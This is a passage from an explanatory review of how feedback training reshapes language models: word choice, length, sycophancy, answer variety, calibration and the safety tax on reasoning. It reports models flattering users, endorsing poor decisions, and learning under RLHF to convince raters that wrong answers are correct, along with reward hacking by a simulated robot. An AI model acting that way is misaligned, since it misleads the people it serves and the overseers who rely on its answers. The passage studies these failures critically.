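The percentage increases are unreliable for the rarest words. In a corpus of 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million means one or two uses, so the rise of 8,343% for "nuanced" could easily have been half or twice as large. The rise in "radar" is probably an accident, because a few of the abstracts were about radar and only the instruction-tuned model stayed on that subject. The rise in "underscore" starts from about ten uses and is much too large to be chance.

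Llama's developers used SFT and DPO between the two versions, along with training for safety and tool use. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause of the overuse, but the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the other training. They therefore tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had the instruction-tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts, removed any that contained notorious words such as "delve", and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the overused words and the other had few. After discarding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings, and participants preferred the version with more of the overused words in 52.4% of them.

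Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they come from 213 people judging the same 30 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the test they report from it compares the rate with zero rather than with 50%, which would mean no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of 1.6 points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

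"Nuanced", the word with the largest rise, also went against the expected pattern. The wordier version won only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off, and their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), had found hints of a similar reaction to "delve". They had not planned the analysis of "nuanced", so its result is tentative.

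Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the whole increase. A win rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.10 points, which at β = 10 multiplies the odds of the wordier version by 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. The comparison is rough because the reward gap is between whole abstracts, not single words. Still, some of the increase probably came from SFT or from stronger preferences that this experiment didn't capture.

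### Longer answers

The evidence on length isolates the feedback stage better, because Singhal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They found that much of the improvement in reward came from longer answers. Training with a reward for length alone reproduced most of ordinary RLHF's improvement over the SFT model. The evaluation may have exaggerated that improvement if its judges shared the training bias toward long answers.

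Feedback can also make answers shorter. In the summaries that Eisenstein and colleagues studied, length rose or fell depending on what the reward model had learned to score highly.

### Agreeing with the user

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, put a short biography of the user before each question. In the political test, some biographies described liberals and others described conservatives. Larger models agreed with users more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research. Models agreed with users about as often before RLHF as after it, so RLHF failed to remove an existing tendency in these experiments. The questions were matters of opinion, so agreeing with the user did not necessarily mean saying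 something false.

Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also studied questions with right answers, and found that five commercial assistants often abandoned correct answers when the user questioned them. In a set of human comparisons, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. During the reinforcement learning of Anthropic's Claude 2, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others did not. The model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

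These mixed results fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that answers that agree with the user earn the higher reward on some prompts, while answers that correct the user earn it on others. So whether RLHF appears to increase sycophancy on a benchmark depends on the benchmark's mix of prompts.

The best-known case in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI released it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later, after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed poor decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

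OpenAI's usual evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy when deciding whether to release a model. The trial could not have been such a test, because it relied on the approval of the same kind of people whose approval had shaped the reward.

The episode is only suggestive evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison in which only the thumbs-up reward differs. It does show how the balance between two rewards can set the direction. If the main reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points lower than a non-flattering one, and the reward from users' ratings scores it 0.5 points higher, the flattering answer comes out 0.1 points ahead in an equal mix and 0.1 points behind when the main reward has three-quarters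 of the weight.

### Answers that persuade raters

Raters can also reward a model for seeming right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After RLHF, the models' answers convinced people more often but were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs.

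The comparison is between models just before and just after feedback training, so the other training stages can't explain the difference. The same mechanism made the simulated robot hold its hand in front of the camera. Wrong answers earn more reward when their faults are hard to find, so training makes those answers more common. Human approval rose while accuracy stayed the same, so a developer would have needed to measure both to see the distortion.

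How far this generalises depends partly on the time limit. If people had been given an hour per answer, or a tool that ran the programs, they would have caught more of the faults, and the reward for hiding them would have been smaller.

### When every wrong answer is "Yes"

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured several behaviours at every stage of the same pipeline. They trained four base models, three Pythia models and Llama-7B, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Each model first went through SFT on the preferred answers, then separately through PPO and DPO.

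| Behaviour | Measure | Change from the base model | Stage mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes | Says "Yes" to a biased statement | From under 40% to over 80% | SFT |
| Ethics | Says "No" when asked whether a wrong act is wrong | From 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | All of them |
| Truthfulness | Picks the true answer to a misleading question | Falls by 25% on average | SFT |
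| Privacy | Reveals personal details it was told to keep private | Rises by 12% on average | PPO and DPO |
| Toxicity | Most toxic of five continuations | No clear change | SFT slightly up, PPO and DPO down |

By developers' standards, ethics improved while stereotyping, truthfulness and privacy got worse. But the changes in ethics and stereotyping may both reflect a model becoming more likely to say "Yes". That was always the good answer in the ethics test, because every act was wrong, and always the bad answer in the stereotype test, because every statement was biased.

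Li and colleagues suggest that training made the models more likely to agree with users, which would explain the stereotype result. It would not obviously explain the ethics result, where the user asks a question without taking a side. Testing models on both a stereotype and its denial would separate prejudice from a general tendency to say "Yes". A model that has become more prejudiced should say "Yes" to the stereotype and "No" to its denial, while one that just says "Yes" more will say it to both.

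The way the researchers recorded answers probably also enlarged the change. In both tests, they recorded only the model's most probable answer to each prompt. If the probability of "Yes" rose from 49% to 51% on every statement, the recorded rate would go from 0% to 100%. A small shift on statements where the model was nearly undecided can therefore double the rate.

Two stages of training moved toxicity in opposite directions. In the training data, 5.7% of the preferred answers were rated highly toxic, and SFT taught the models to imitate them. A larger share of the rejected answers, 8.6%, were highly toxic, so PPO and DPO then taught the models to avoid toxic text. Comparing only the first and last models would wrongly suggest that training had no effect on toxicity.

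Li and colleagues also measured perplexity on the models' own continuations of toxic prompts. Perplexity expresses a model's uncertainty at each step as a number of equally likely tokens.

| Model | Base | After SFT | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 7.10 | 6.32 | 6.25 | 6.15 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.78 | 6.64 | 6.43 | 6.40 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.55 | 6.08 | 5.92 | 6.02 |
| Llama-7B | 6.38 | 6.10 | 5.72 | 5.94 |

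Perplexity fell in all four models during SFT and fell further during both PPO and DPO. The average fall was 0.42 during SFT, 0.21 during PPO and 0.16 during DPO. The error margins, at most 0.03, come from regenerating the text, not from repeating the training. Still, a fall in every model at every stage is hard to attribute to chance. The further falls during PPO and DPO also mean that part of the narrowing came from training on human comparisons, though more came from SFT on average.

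### Political opinions

Perez and colleagues found that more RLHF led models to express stronger views on gun rights and immigration. Reward models may account for some of the political lean people notice in finished assistants. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) found that public reward models trained on human preferences tended to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and that the gap was wider in larger models.

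Fulay and colleagues found the same left lean in reward models they trained only on datasets meant to teach the difference between true and false statements, so raters' politics need not be the cause. Post-training also does not have to push opinions to the left. When Liu and colleagues chose which political side held the majority in the training data, training amplified the lean toward that side, whichever it was.

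### A bias that training hardly moved

Feedback training can also leave a bias almost where it was. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied how models judge speakers of African American English. They gave a model the same message in that dialect and in standard American English, followed by "He is", and compared the probabilities of words such as "lazy" or "intelligent". A trait's score is

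average of log [P(trait after the dialect version) / P(trait after the standard version)]

A positive score ties the trait to the dialect. Because the two versions mean the same, the design is a mirrored prompt for dialect.

Earlier researchers had found the strongest hidden bias of this kind in models trained with human feedback, but they had compared finished models. Barnhart and colleagues instead trained Llama 3 8B on HH-RLHF, using DPO and two other preference methods. Before training, the model associated the dialect with both very favourable and very unfavourable traits, and standard English with neutral ones. This pattern was much the same after training with any of the three methods. Mistral, another base model, started with a different pattern, which also persisted. Associations with explicit labels such as "Black" and "White" changed more, but those measurements were noisy because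 there were few labels.

DPO raised the average trait score in the matched test slightly, by 0.175, which means that trait words became about 19% more probable after the dialect version relative to the standard one. When SFT came first, the score rose by only 0.053. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT hardens a model's biases. The smaller rise could also occur if SFT left the model closer to the preferred answers, so that DPO had less to change.

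Another explanation for the small effect is that few of the comparisons in HH-RLHF involve dialect, so the reward gap for these associations was probably close to zero. The researchers also updated only a small set of added parameters. Meta's instruction-tuned version of Llama 3, which had much more training, had a flatter pattern than the base model. Its scores were almost all negative, meaning that it associated nearly every trait with standard English. Meta's full pipeline had lowered the average score, whereas the researchers' lighter training had raised it.

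## Does feedback training make outputs less varied, and is that a distortion?

Training can make a model's answers less varied and still move them further from what the developer wants. Suppose a base model asked to flip an imaginary coin says "heads" half the time, and training raises that rate to 90%. Two answers now usually agree, so sampling noise is lower, but the model's rate of heads is 40 percentage points above a fair coin's.

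Averaging across training runs can also hide a loss of variety. If five runs produce models that nearly always say "heads" and five produce models that nearly always say "tails", the average rate of heads is still about 50%, and training appears to have added only noise. Yet all ten models have changed in the same direction, because each now gives less varied answers. Detecting this change requires a measure that ignores which answer a model favours.

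### Counting coincidences

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same:

C(p) = Σ p(x)²

A fair coin has a collision probability, C, of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. For the model that says "heads" 90% of the time, C is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The collision ratio, R, is the model's C divided by the target's, so here it is 0.82/0.5 = 1.64. A model with R above 1 varies too little, which researchers call mode collapse, and a model with R below 1 varies too much. The inverse, 1/C, is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability, which is 2 for the coin and about 1.2 for the model.

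Two long texts almost never match exactly, so the researchers score each pair's similarity from 0 to 1 instead of checking whether the texts are the same, then average the scores over pairs.

R does not measure which answers a model gives. If 90% of a population says "heads" and a model says "tails" 90% of the time, R is exactly 1.

### How noise between runs reduces variety

Let p be the target's probabilities, and let b be the bias, the average of the trained models' probabilities over many training runs minus p. Skobelev and colleagues show that

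average R = 1 + [variance between runs + Σ b(x)² + 2 Σ p(x)b(x)] / C(p)

The first two terms in the brackets can't be negative, so they can only make models more uniform. The last term, the alignment, is positive if the bias favours answers already common in the target and negative if it favours rare ones. Suppose 60% of a population prefers coffee and 40% prefers tea, so C(p) is 0.52.

| Share of "coffee" in the trained models | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Average R |
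|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in half the runs, 50% in the rest | 0.08 | 0.02 | +0.04 | 1.27 |
| 50% in every run | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| 90% in half the runs, 30% in the rest | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |

In the last row, the models' probabilities are right on average and their errors are pure noise, but that noise still makes their answers too uniform on average. Collisions depend on squared probabilities, so a run that overshoots a probability adds more collisions than an equal undershoot removes.

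Skobelev and colleagues tested the formula on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes, each with its own data and random seed. In the first language, models that started from random parameters were too varied at the smallest dataset size and too uniform at most others. In the second, the models started with a preference for a few common tokens. With 500 training sequences, their average R was about 4.5. Variance between runs alone would have made it 4.9, but the alignment term was negative and lowered it slightly.

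### What more data can correct

SFT has no built-in tendency to make a model too uniform, and with enough data it should bring the variety to the right level. The reason is a bound that Skobelev and colleagues prove:

|C(model) − C(target)| ≤ √KL(target‖model)

The loss that SFT minimises equals this KL divergence plus a constant, so as training brings the divergence towards zero, the gap in variety must also shrink to zero. For the model that outputs "heads" 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51, which limits the gap to at most 0.71. The actual gap is 0.32. The bound is much weaker for long texts because their divergence adds up over all the tokens. Once the divergence passes 1, the bound adds no information, since two collision probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

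The researchers therefore also tested the prediction on human data. They gave four instruction-tuned models, two Gemma and two Qwen, a demographic profile and a question from one of three large opinion surveys, then compared each model's spread of answers with that of real respondents who fitted the profile. Three of the models were too uniform on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had medians between 0.99 and 1.10.

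However, Qwen3.5-2B did not imitate the respondents well. For every model and survey, the researchers measured what share of the probability would have to move between answers to match the respondents. The median was never below 32%, even for the model whose answers were almost exactly as varied as the respondents'.

Then they fine-tuned the models on real respondents' answers. With more than about 3,000 examples, the median R was within 10% of 1 for all four models on all three surveys. With the full data, the share of misplaced probability fell to between 6% and 11%. But training on only a little data could move R away from 1. On one survey, Qwen3.5-2B's R rose from 0.99 to 2.22 early in the sweep before it recovered.

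In a third experiment, the researchers compared the structure of programs written by the models with that of accepted human solutions to the same problems. Before fine-tuning, the median R ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models too varied and both Gemma models too uniform. SFT on the human programs moved all four medians closer to 1. One model had usable results for only 986 of the 2,647 problems before fine-tuning, but the improvement also appeared when the researchers compared the same problems before and after.

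These experiments don't show what made three of the models too uniform on surveys in the first place. All four had already been through post-training, and the researchers did not test their base versions. The optimistic result also applies only to SFT on examples from the target population. For training on preferences, Skobelev and colleagues split the gap in two:

average C(model) − C(target) = [average C(model) − C(optimum)] + [C(optimum) − C(target)]

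The optimum is the model that perfect training would produce. More data can shrink the first bracket, but the second depends on the objective. The formula for optimisation implies that a 60 to 40 preference for coffee becomes about 98 to 2 at β = 10 if the model starts out evenly split. That optimum has a collision probability of 0.97, compared with the population's 0.52, so R is about 1.9. Collecting more comparisons would make the 60% estimate more precise but would not remove this exaggeration.

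### Which training stage narrows the answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of this in real training. According to Skobelev and colleagues, it found that RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts, but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

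*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B by having each write 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was". The chat model's continuations fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were more spread out. When Mohammadi steered the chat model away from its usual answers, it returned to one of them. Mohammadi attributes the narrowing to RLHF, but Llama-2-chat had also been through SFT, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

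Separating them requires measuring variety after every stage, as Karouzos, Tan and Aletras did for three lines of the open model Olmo 3 in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). The Think line learned from about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models. The Instruct line learned from a broader mixture without reasoning traces, and the RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers drew 16 answers, turned them into embeddings and measured the average distance between pairs. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's variety.

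| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, most of the loss of variety occurred during SFT, and DPO had a large effect only in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model's outputs were already so uniform after SFT that DPO had little variety left to remove.

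Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. It raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. SFT therefore reduced variety with Think's data and restored some of it with Instruct's broader mixture.

These results don't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check and Instruct's preference data included pairs judged by a GPT model. The Think and Instruct lines are also single training runs. Variation between runs could explain their changes of 4 or 5 points, but is much less likely to explain the losses of 62 and 23 points.

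The outputs narrowed more in meaning than in wording. On a story-writing task, a measure of varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished Think model, while the distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only repeated phrases would therefore have shown a gain in variety.

Making the Think models answer without reasoning first didn't restore the variety, and it lowered their accuracy on school mathematics by 18 points. The researchers conclude that the uniformity comes from what the models learned, not from the format of their answers.

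### Ten samples, one answer

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, looked for questions to which a model gives practically only one answer. (Liu uses "alignment tax" to mean a loss of variety, not of capability.) Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers together. The main model was the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B.

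When Liu sorted each question's ten answers by shared pairs of letters, all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Sorting by embeddings raised the figure to 79%. A stricter rule, which groups two answers only if each logically implies the other, gave 6% to 9% on a subset of 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the letter-pair rule. Each percentage depends on how different two answers must be to count as different, so none of them is the true rate.

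The measured variety also depends on answer length. When Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 tokens to 200, the share of 50 questions whose answers all fell into a single group dropped from 32% to 8%. Part of that drop comes from the measure rather than the model, because longer answers have more room to differ in incidental details.

Comparisons under one fixed rule are more reliable. Under the letter-pair rule, the base version of Qwen3-14B gave answers that formed a single group on 1% of the 200 questions, compared with 28.5% for the instruction-tuned version. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6. Post-training as a whole had a large effect here, but the effect isn't universal. Answers from Mistral-7B-Instruct, another instruction-tuned model, formed a single group on only 1% of the questions.

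Liu attributes the collapse to DPO rather than SFT, based on results from Zephyr, a model with public checkpoints after each stage. Of the 200 questions, the number with a single group rose from none in the base model to three (1.5%) after SFT and eight (4%) after DPO. But the average number of groups fell by nearly the same amount in each stage, from 9.28 to 8.63 during SFT and then to 8.01 during DPO.

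In Tülu 3, SFT lowered the average from 9.46 to 9.02, then DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raised it to 9.31. So preference training does not narrow answers in every pipeline. Zephyr's comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgments, so its DPO result is evidence about the training method, not about human raters' errors.

### A taste for the familiar

Human raters may still contribute a bias of their own. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls it typicality bias, a preference for text that seems familiar. The study measured familiarity by an answer's probability under a base model. Raters might favour probable answers because those are more often right, so the study compared answers matched on correctness. Skobelev and colleagues report that raters still tended to choose the answer that the base model found more probable. Because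 the answers were matched only on correctness, the more probable ones may also have been clearer, and preferring clarity would not be a mistake.

Such a taste turns into a loss of variety through the optimisation formula. Suppose raters unwittingly add t × log π₀(y) to an answer's reward, where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of the answer. Training then gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + βt) × exp(β × quality)

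Suppose three equally good answers start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the bonus, training would leave these probabilities unchanged. With t = 0.1 and β = 10, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. The collision probability rises from 0.38 to 0.50. The effect has a consistent direction because the bonus always favours answers that were already common.

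*Verbalized Sampling* proposes restoring variety by changing the prompt. Instead of asking for one joke, the user asks for several with their probabilities and picks among them. The most typical reply to that request is a varied list. According to Liu, the study found that its measure of variety fell from 20.8% to 10.8% after DPO, and that the new prompt recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety without retraining. If a prompt can bring the variety back, training made the less common answers rarer but did not remove the model's ability to produce them.

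Slocum and colleagues change the training objective instead. The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(trained‖starting) = cross-entropy − entropy

The cross-entropy is high when the trained model writes things the starting model would rarely write, and the entropy is high when the trained model spreads its probability widely. Ordinary RLHF and DPO weight the two equally. Slocum and colleagues give the entropy τ times as much weight, which in theory raises the probability of every complete answer to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. At β = 10, the 60 to 40 preference for coffee became 98 to 2. It would be 88 to 12 with τ = 2, and 60 to 40 again with τ = 10.

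People usually get more variety by raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probability distribution for each token. Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor, and it kept writing about a Dr. Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, one of its stories turned into fragments of computer code. Their method increased variety with much less damage.

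More variety helped on some mathematics problems but not on others. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, the more varied model, given 128 attempts, beat ordinary DPO by 10%, presumably because it tried more approaches.

### Does training make models overconfident?

Concentrating probability on fewer answers also changes how confident a model is. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the sizes of the gaps.

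Expected calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. It is 0.2 both for a model that is 90% confident and right 70% of the time and for one that is 70% confident and right 90% of the time. Finding the direction of the error requires subtracting accuracy from confidence and keeping the sign.

In the classic example, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained model's confidence on part of MMLU closely matched its accuracy, and post-training weakened the match. OpenAI compared the model only before and after all of post-training, so the result doesn't show which stage weakened it.

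Slocum and colleagues (2025) took a Mistral-7B model that had been through SFT and trained it further with DPO, which made its calibration on TruthfulQA and MMLU clearly worse. When they gave entropy more weight, the calibration error soon fell below the SFT model's, while accuracy stayed similar to DPO's. Only the entropy weight changed between these versions, so this is good evidence that DPO harmed calibration by sharpening the model's output distribution. But the comparisons came from UltraFeedback, which doesn't use human raters, so DPO can harm calibration even without human feedback.

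Sharpening makes a model more confident, but not always overconfident. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives its preferred one a probability of 70% and is right 80% of the time. It is underconfident by 10 points. If training squares the odds, its confidence rises to 84%, and with the same accuracy it is now overconfident by 4 points. Its confidence rose, as expected, but its calibration improved. A model that was well calibrated before such training will become overconfident unless its accuracy rises as much as its confidence.

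More recently, Liu found severe overconfidence in one setting. When asked to judge its own answers to TruthfulQA questions, a finished model rated 89.7% of them true, but only 41.9% were correct. TruthfulQA questions are designed to draw confident mistakes from people and models, so the 48-point gap is probably much larger than it would be on ordinary questions. Liu also had no measurement from before post-training for comparison.

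The problem also varied by task. On school mathematics, the model's next-token predictions were noticeably less confident in wrong solutions than in right ones. On TruthfulQA, confidence was almost unrelated to correctness. The error is therefore most likely toward overconfidence, but none of these studies repeated the training with different seeds or tested enough tasks to show that this is consistent.

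Calibration can also be improved after training, at least as measured by expected calibration error. Liu reduced this error on TruthfulQA from 0.182 to 0.021 with Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a model's raw certainty into a probability of being right. The Brier score, which is based on squared errors, improved only to 0.247. About 55% of the answers were correct by the labels Liu used, so giving every answer a 55% chance would have scored 0.248. The adjusted probabilities were accurate on average but hardly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones.

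### When narrowing is the aim

A developer may want much of this narrowing. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of text that can be conditioned on an observation. A prompt conditions the model by limiting its predictions to cases in which the prompt's text appears. The researchers also count fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as conditioning, though they are unsure how well this idea fits RLHF.

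If feedback training works like conditioning, it should reduce variety. Given a question, a base model may continue with an answer, a second question or a forum user's complaint, and conditioning on the reply being helpful should remove the last two. Exact conditioning removes the outputs that fail the condition and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

Suppose a base model gives good answer A 40% of the time, good answer B 10% of the time, and bad answers that never repeat the other 50%. Training that only removes the bad answers gives A 80% and B 20%. The model then repeats itself four times as often as the base model, so R is 4 relative to all the base model's answers but 1 relative to its good answers alone. If training also squared the odds of A over B, as typicality bias did in the earlier example, the split would be 94% to 6%, and R would be 1.3 even relative to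 the good answers. Only this second narrowing is a distortion, provided the developer wanted to keep the original balance between A and B.

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers, using six tasks with checkable answers. The share was 83% for following precise formatting instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems and under 10% for another. Nearly all of the variety lost on that last set was therefore among incorrect answers.

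A developer gains less from taking the majority of several attempts when the model's correct answers are less varied. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. One was a Think model with its reasoning switched off, and the other was an RL-Zero model with twice the variety among its correct answers. Taking the majority of 16 attempts raised the Think model's accuracy by 7 points and the RL-Zero model's by 15. On TruthfulQA, majority voting lowered every model's accuracy, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

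Stories have no correct answer to condition on. The base model's 16 stories for a prompt were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, and the finished Think and Instruct models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. But a judge model preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Someone who asks for a single story is probably better off with the finished model. People who read many of its stories get less variety, and a rater who compares two stories at a time can't detect that loss.

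## Does safety training lower all abilities evenly or only some?

Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests can lower its scores in mathematics or translation, even if the training examples contain neither. If the training only makes answers less reliable, all scores should fall at about the same rate, but if it pushes the model away from particular abilities, a few should fall much further than the rest.

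Researchers call a loss of ability from alignment training an alignment tax, or a safety tax when safety training alone causes it. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a safety-training method for reasoning models, measures the tax by comparing the model's reasoning just before and after safety training. By this measure, there is no tax if the model reasons as well or better afterwards.

### From a tax to a bonus

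In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) found that mild measures, such as a carefully written prompt, did not hurt large models' performance. In 2022, InstructGPT's training lowered its scores in reading comprehension and translation, and its developers reduced those losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. The same year, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues reported that RLHF lowered small models' scores on many tests, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored as well as before or better.

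The bonus, or negative tax, plausibly arises because a base model may continue a question with another question, and training teaches it to answer. Critics reply that the ability was already there and only became easier to test. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) think this explains much of the improvement they found after post-training in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. Some reported gains are also too small to mean anything. In one experiment described below, safety training raised a Llama model's GPQA score from 22.9% to 26.9%, but guessing would give about 25%.

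Reviews disagree about whether safety training must reduce other abilities. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax" as a loss of ability that safety fine-tuning inevitably causes. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss. Bai and colleagues' larger models are a counterexample to the claim that the loss is inevitable, at least on the tests used.

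The clearest evidence about human feedback comes from *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), because it compares a model just before and just after the feedback stage. The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to train OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on ChatGPT conversations. In the feedback stage, they repeatedly picked answers by best-of-N and fine-tuned the model on them, using human comparisons from HH-RLHF.

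As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. A developer who stopped training early could therefore have reported better common-sense scores but worse translation and reading comprehension.

### What an even loss looks like

Scores can fall by different amounts even when training damages every task equally. Suppose that training replaces a share e of a model's answers with random guesses, on every task alike. On questions with k options, an accuracy of a becomes

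a′ = (1 − e)a + e/k

If random guesses replace 10% of a model's answers (e = 0.1), accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 74.5%, or from 50% to 47.5%. On open-ended questions, where a guess is almost never right, 60% falls to 54%. The drops are 5.5, 2.5 and 6 points, although the rate of corruption is the same.

To test for an even loss, solve the formula for e on each task:

e = (a − a′) / (a − 1/k)

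For open-ended questions, the formula has no 1/k term. If e is about the same across tasks, an even loss explains the results. If no single e fits all the tasks, the loss is probably selective. The method fails on tasks where the model was already close to guessing, because the denominator is close to zero.

No positive e fits a task whose score rises. Training may still have caused an even loss, though, if it damaged all tasks equally and also helped some of them. This could explain why common-sense scores rose and then fell in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

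### Reasoning models trained to refuse

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured large losses in reasoning models. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open model that reasons at length before answering, on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, using SFT with no human comparisons. The DirectRefusal dataset paired harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while the SafeChain dataset contained long reasoning.

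DirectRefusal cut the rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. It also left the model worse at all three reasoning tests than the ordinary Qwen model from which s1.1 was made. The tests were AIME24 (30 competition problems), MATH500 (500 easier problems) and GPQA. The last two columns give the value of e that would explain each drop if the lost answers became guesses or if they became refusals.

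| Test | Before | After DirectRefusal | e, if guesses | e, if refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 40.0% | 13.3% | 67% | 67% |
| GPQA | 58.6% | 35.4% | 69% | 40% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 48.8% | 47% | 47% |

GPQA questions have four options, so a model that guesses when it can no longer solve them still gets about a quarter right, while a model that refuses gets none. The estimated loss is therefore largest on GPQA if the model guessed and smallest there if it refused. The samples are also small. If the model guessed, GPQA's e is only about two standard errors above MATH500's, and AIME24's e is based on a fall from twelve solved problems to four. These results are strong evidence of a large loss, but only weak evidence that some abilities fell more than others.

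SafeChain did less damage but also improved safety less. Harmful answers fell only to 30.8%, while scores fell to 30% on AIME24, 51.5% on GPQA and 87.4% on MATH500. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, and Huang and colleagues present their result as contradicting this.

They conclude that safety training makes a model safer but worse at reasoning. However, one of their models got worse at reasoning without becoming safer. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B's GPQA score fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, while its rate of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The drop in GPQA is about 16 of 198 questions, and some of it may be chance. Fine-tuning on any 1,000 unfamiliar examples might have had a similar effect. Comparing this model with one fine-tuned on 1,000 harmless examples in the same format would show how much of the loss comes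 from the safety content.

Huang and colleagues suggest that safety data does less harm when it resembles what the model already writes. SafeChain's answers came from a larger DeepSeek model, and a DeepSeek model trained on them lost only one point on GPQA. DirectRefusal's short reasoning may also have done harm by teaching the model to think briefly about everything. But *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning, so brevity alone may not explain the harm.

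### Long solutions break more easily

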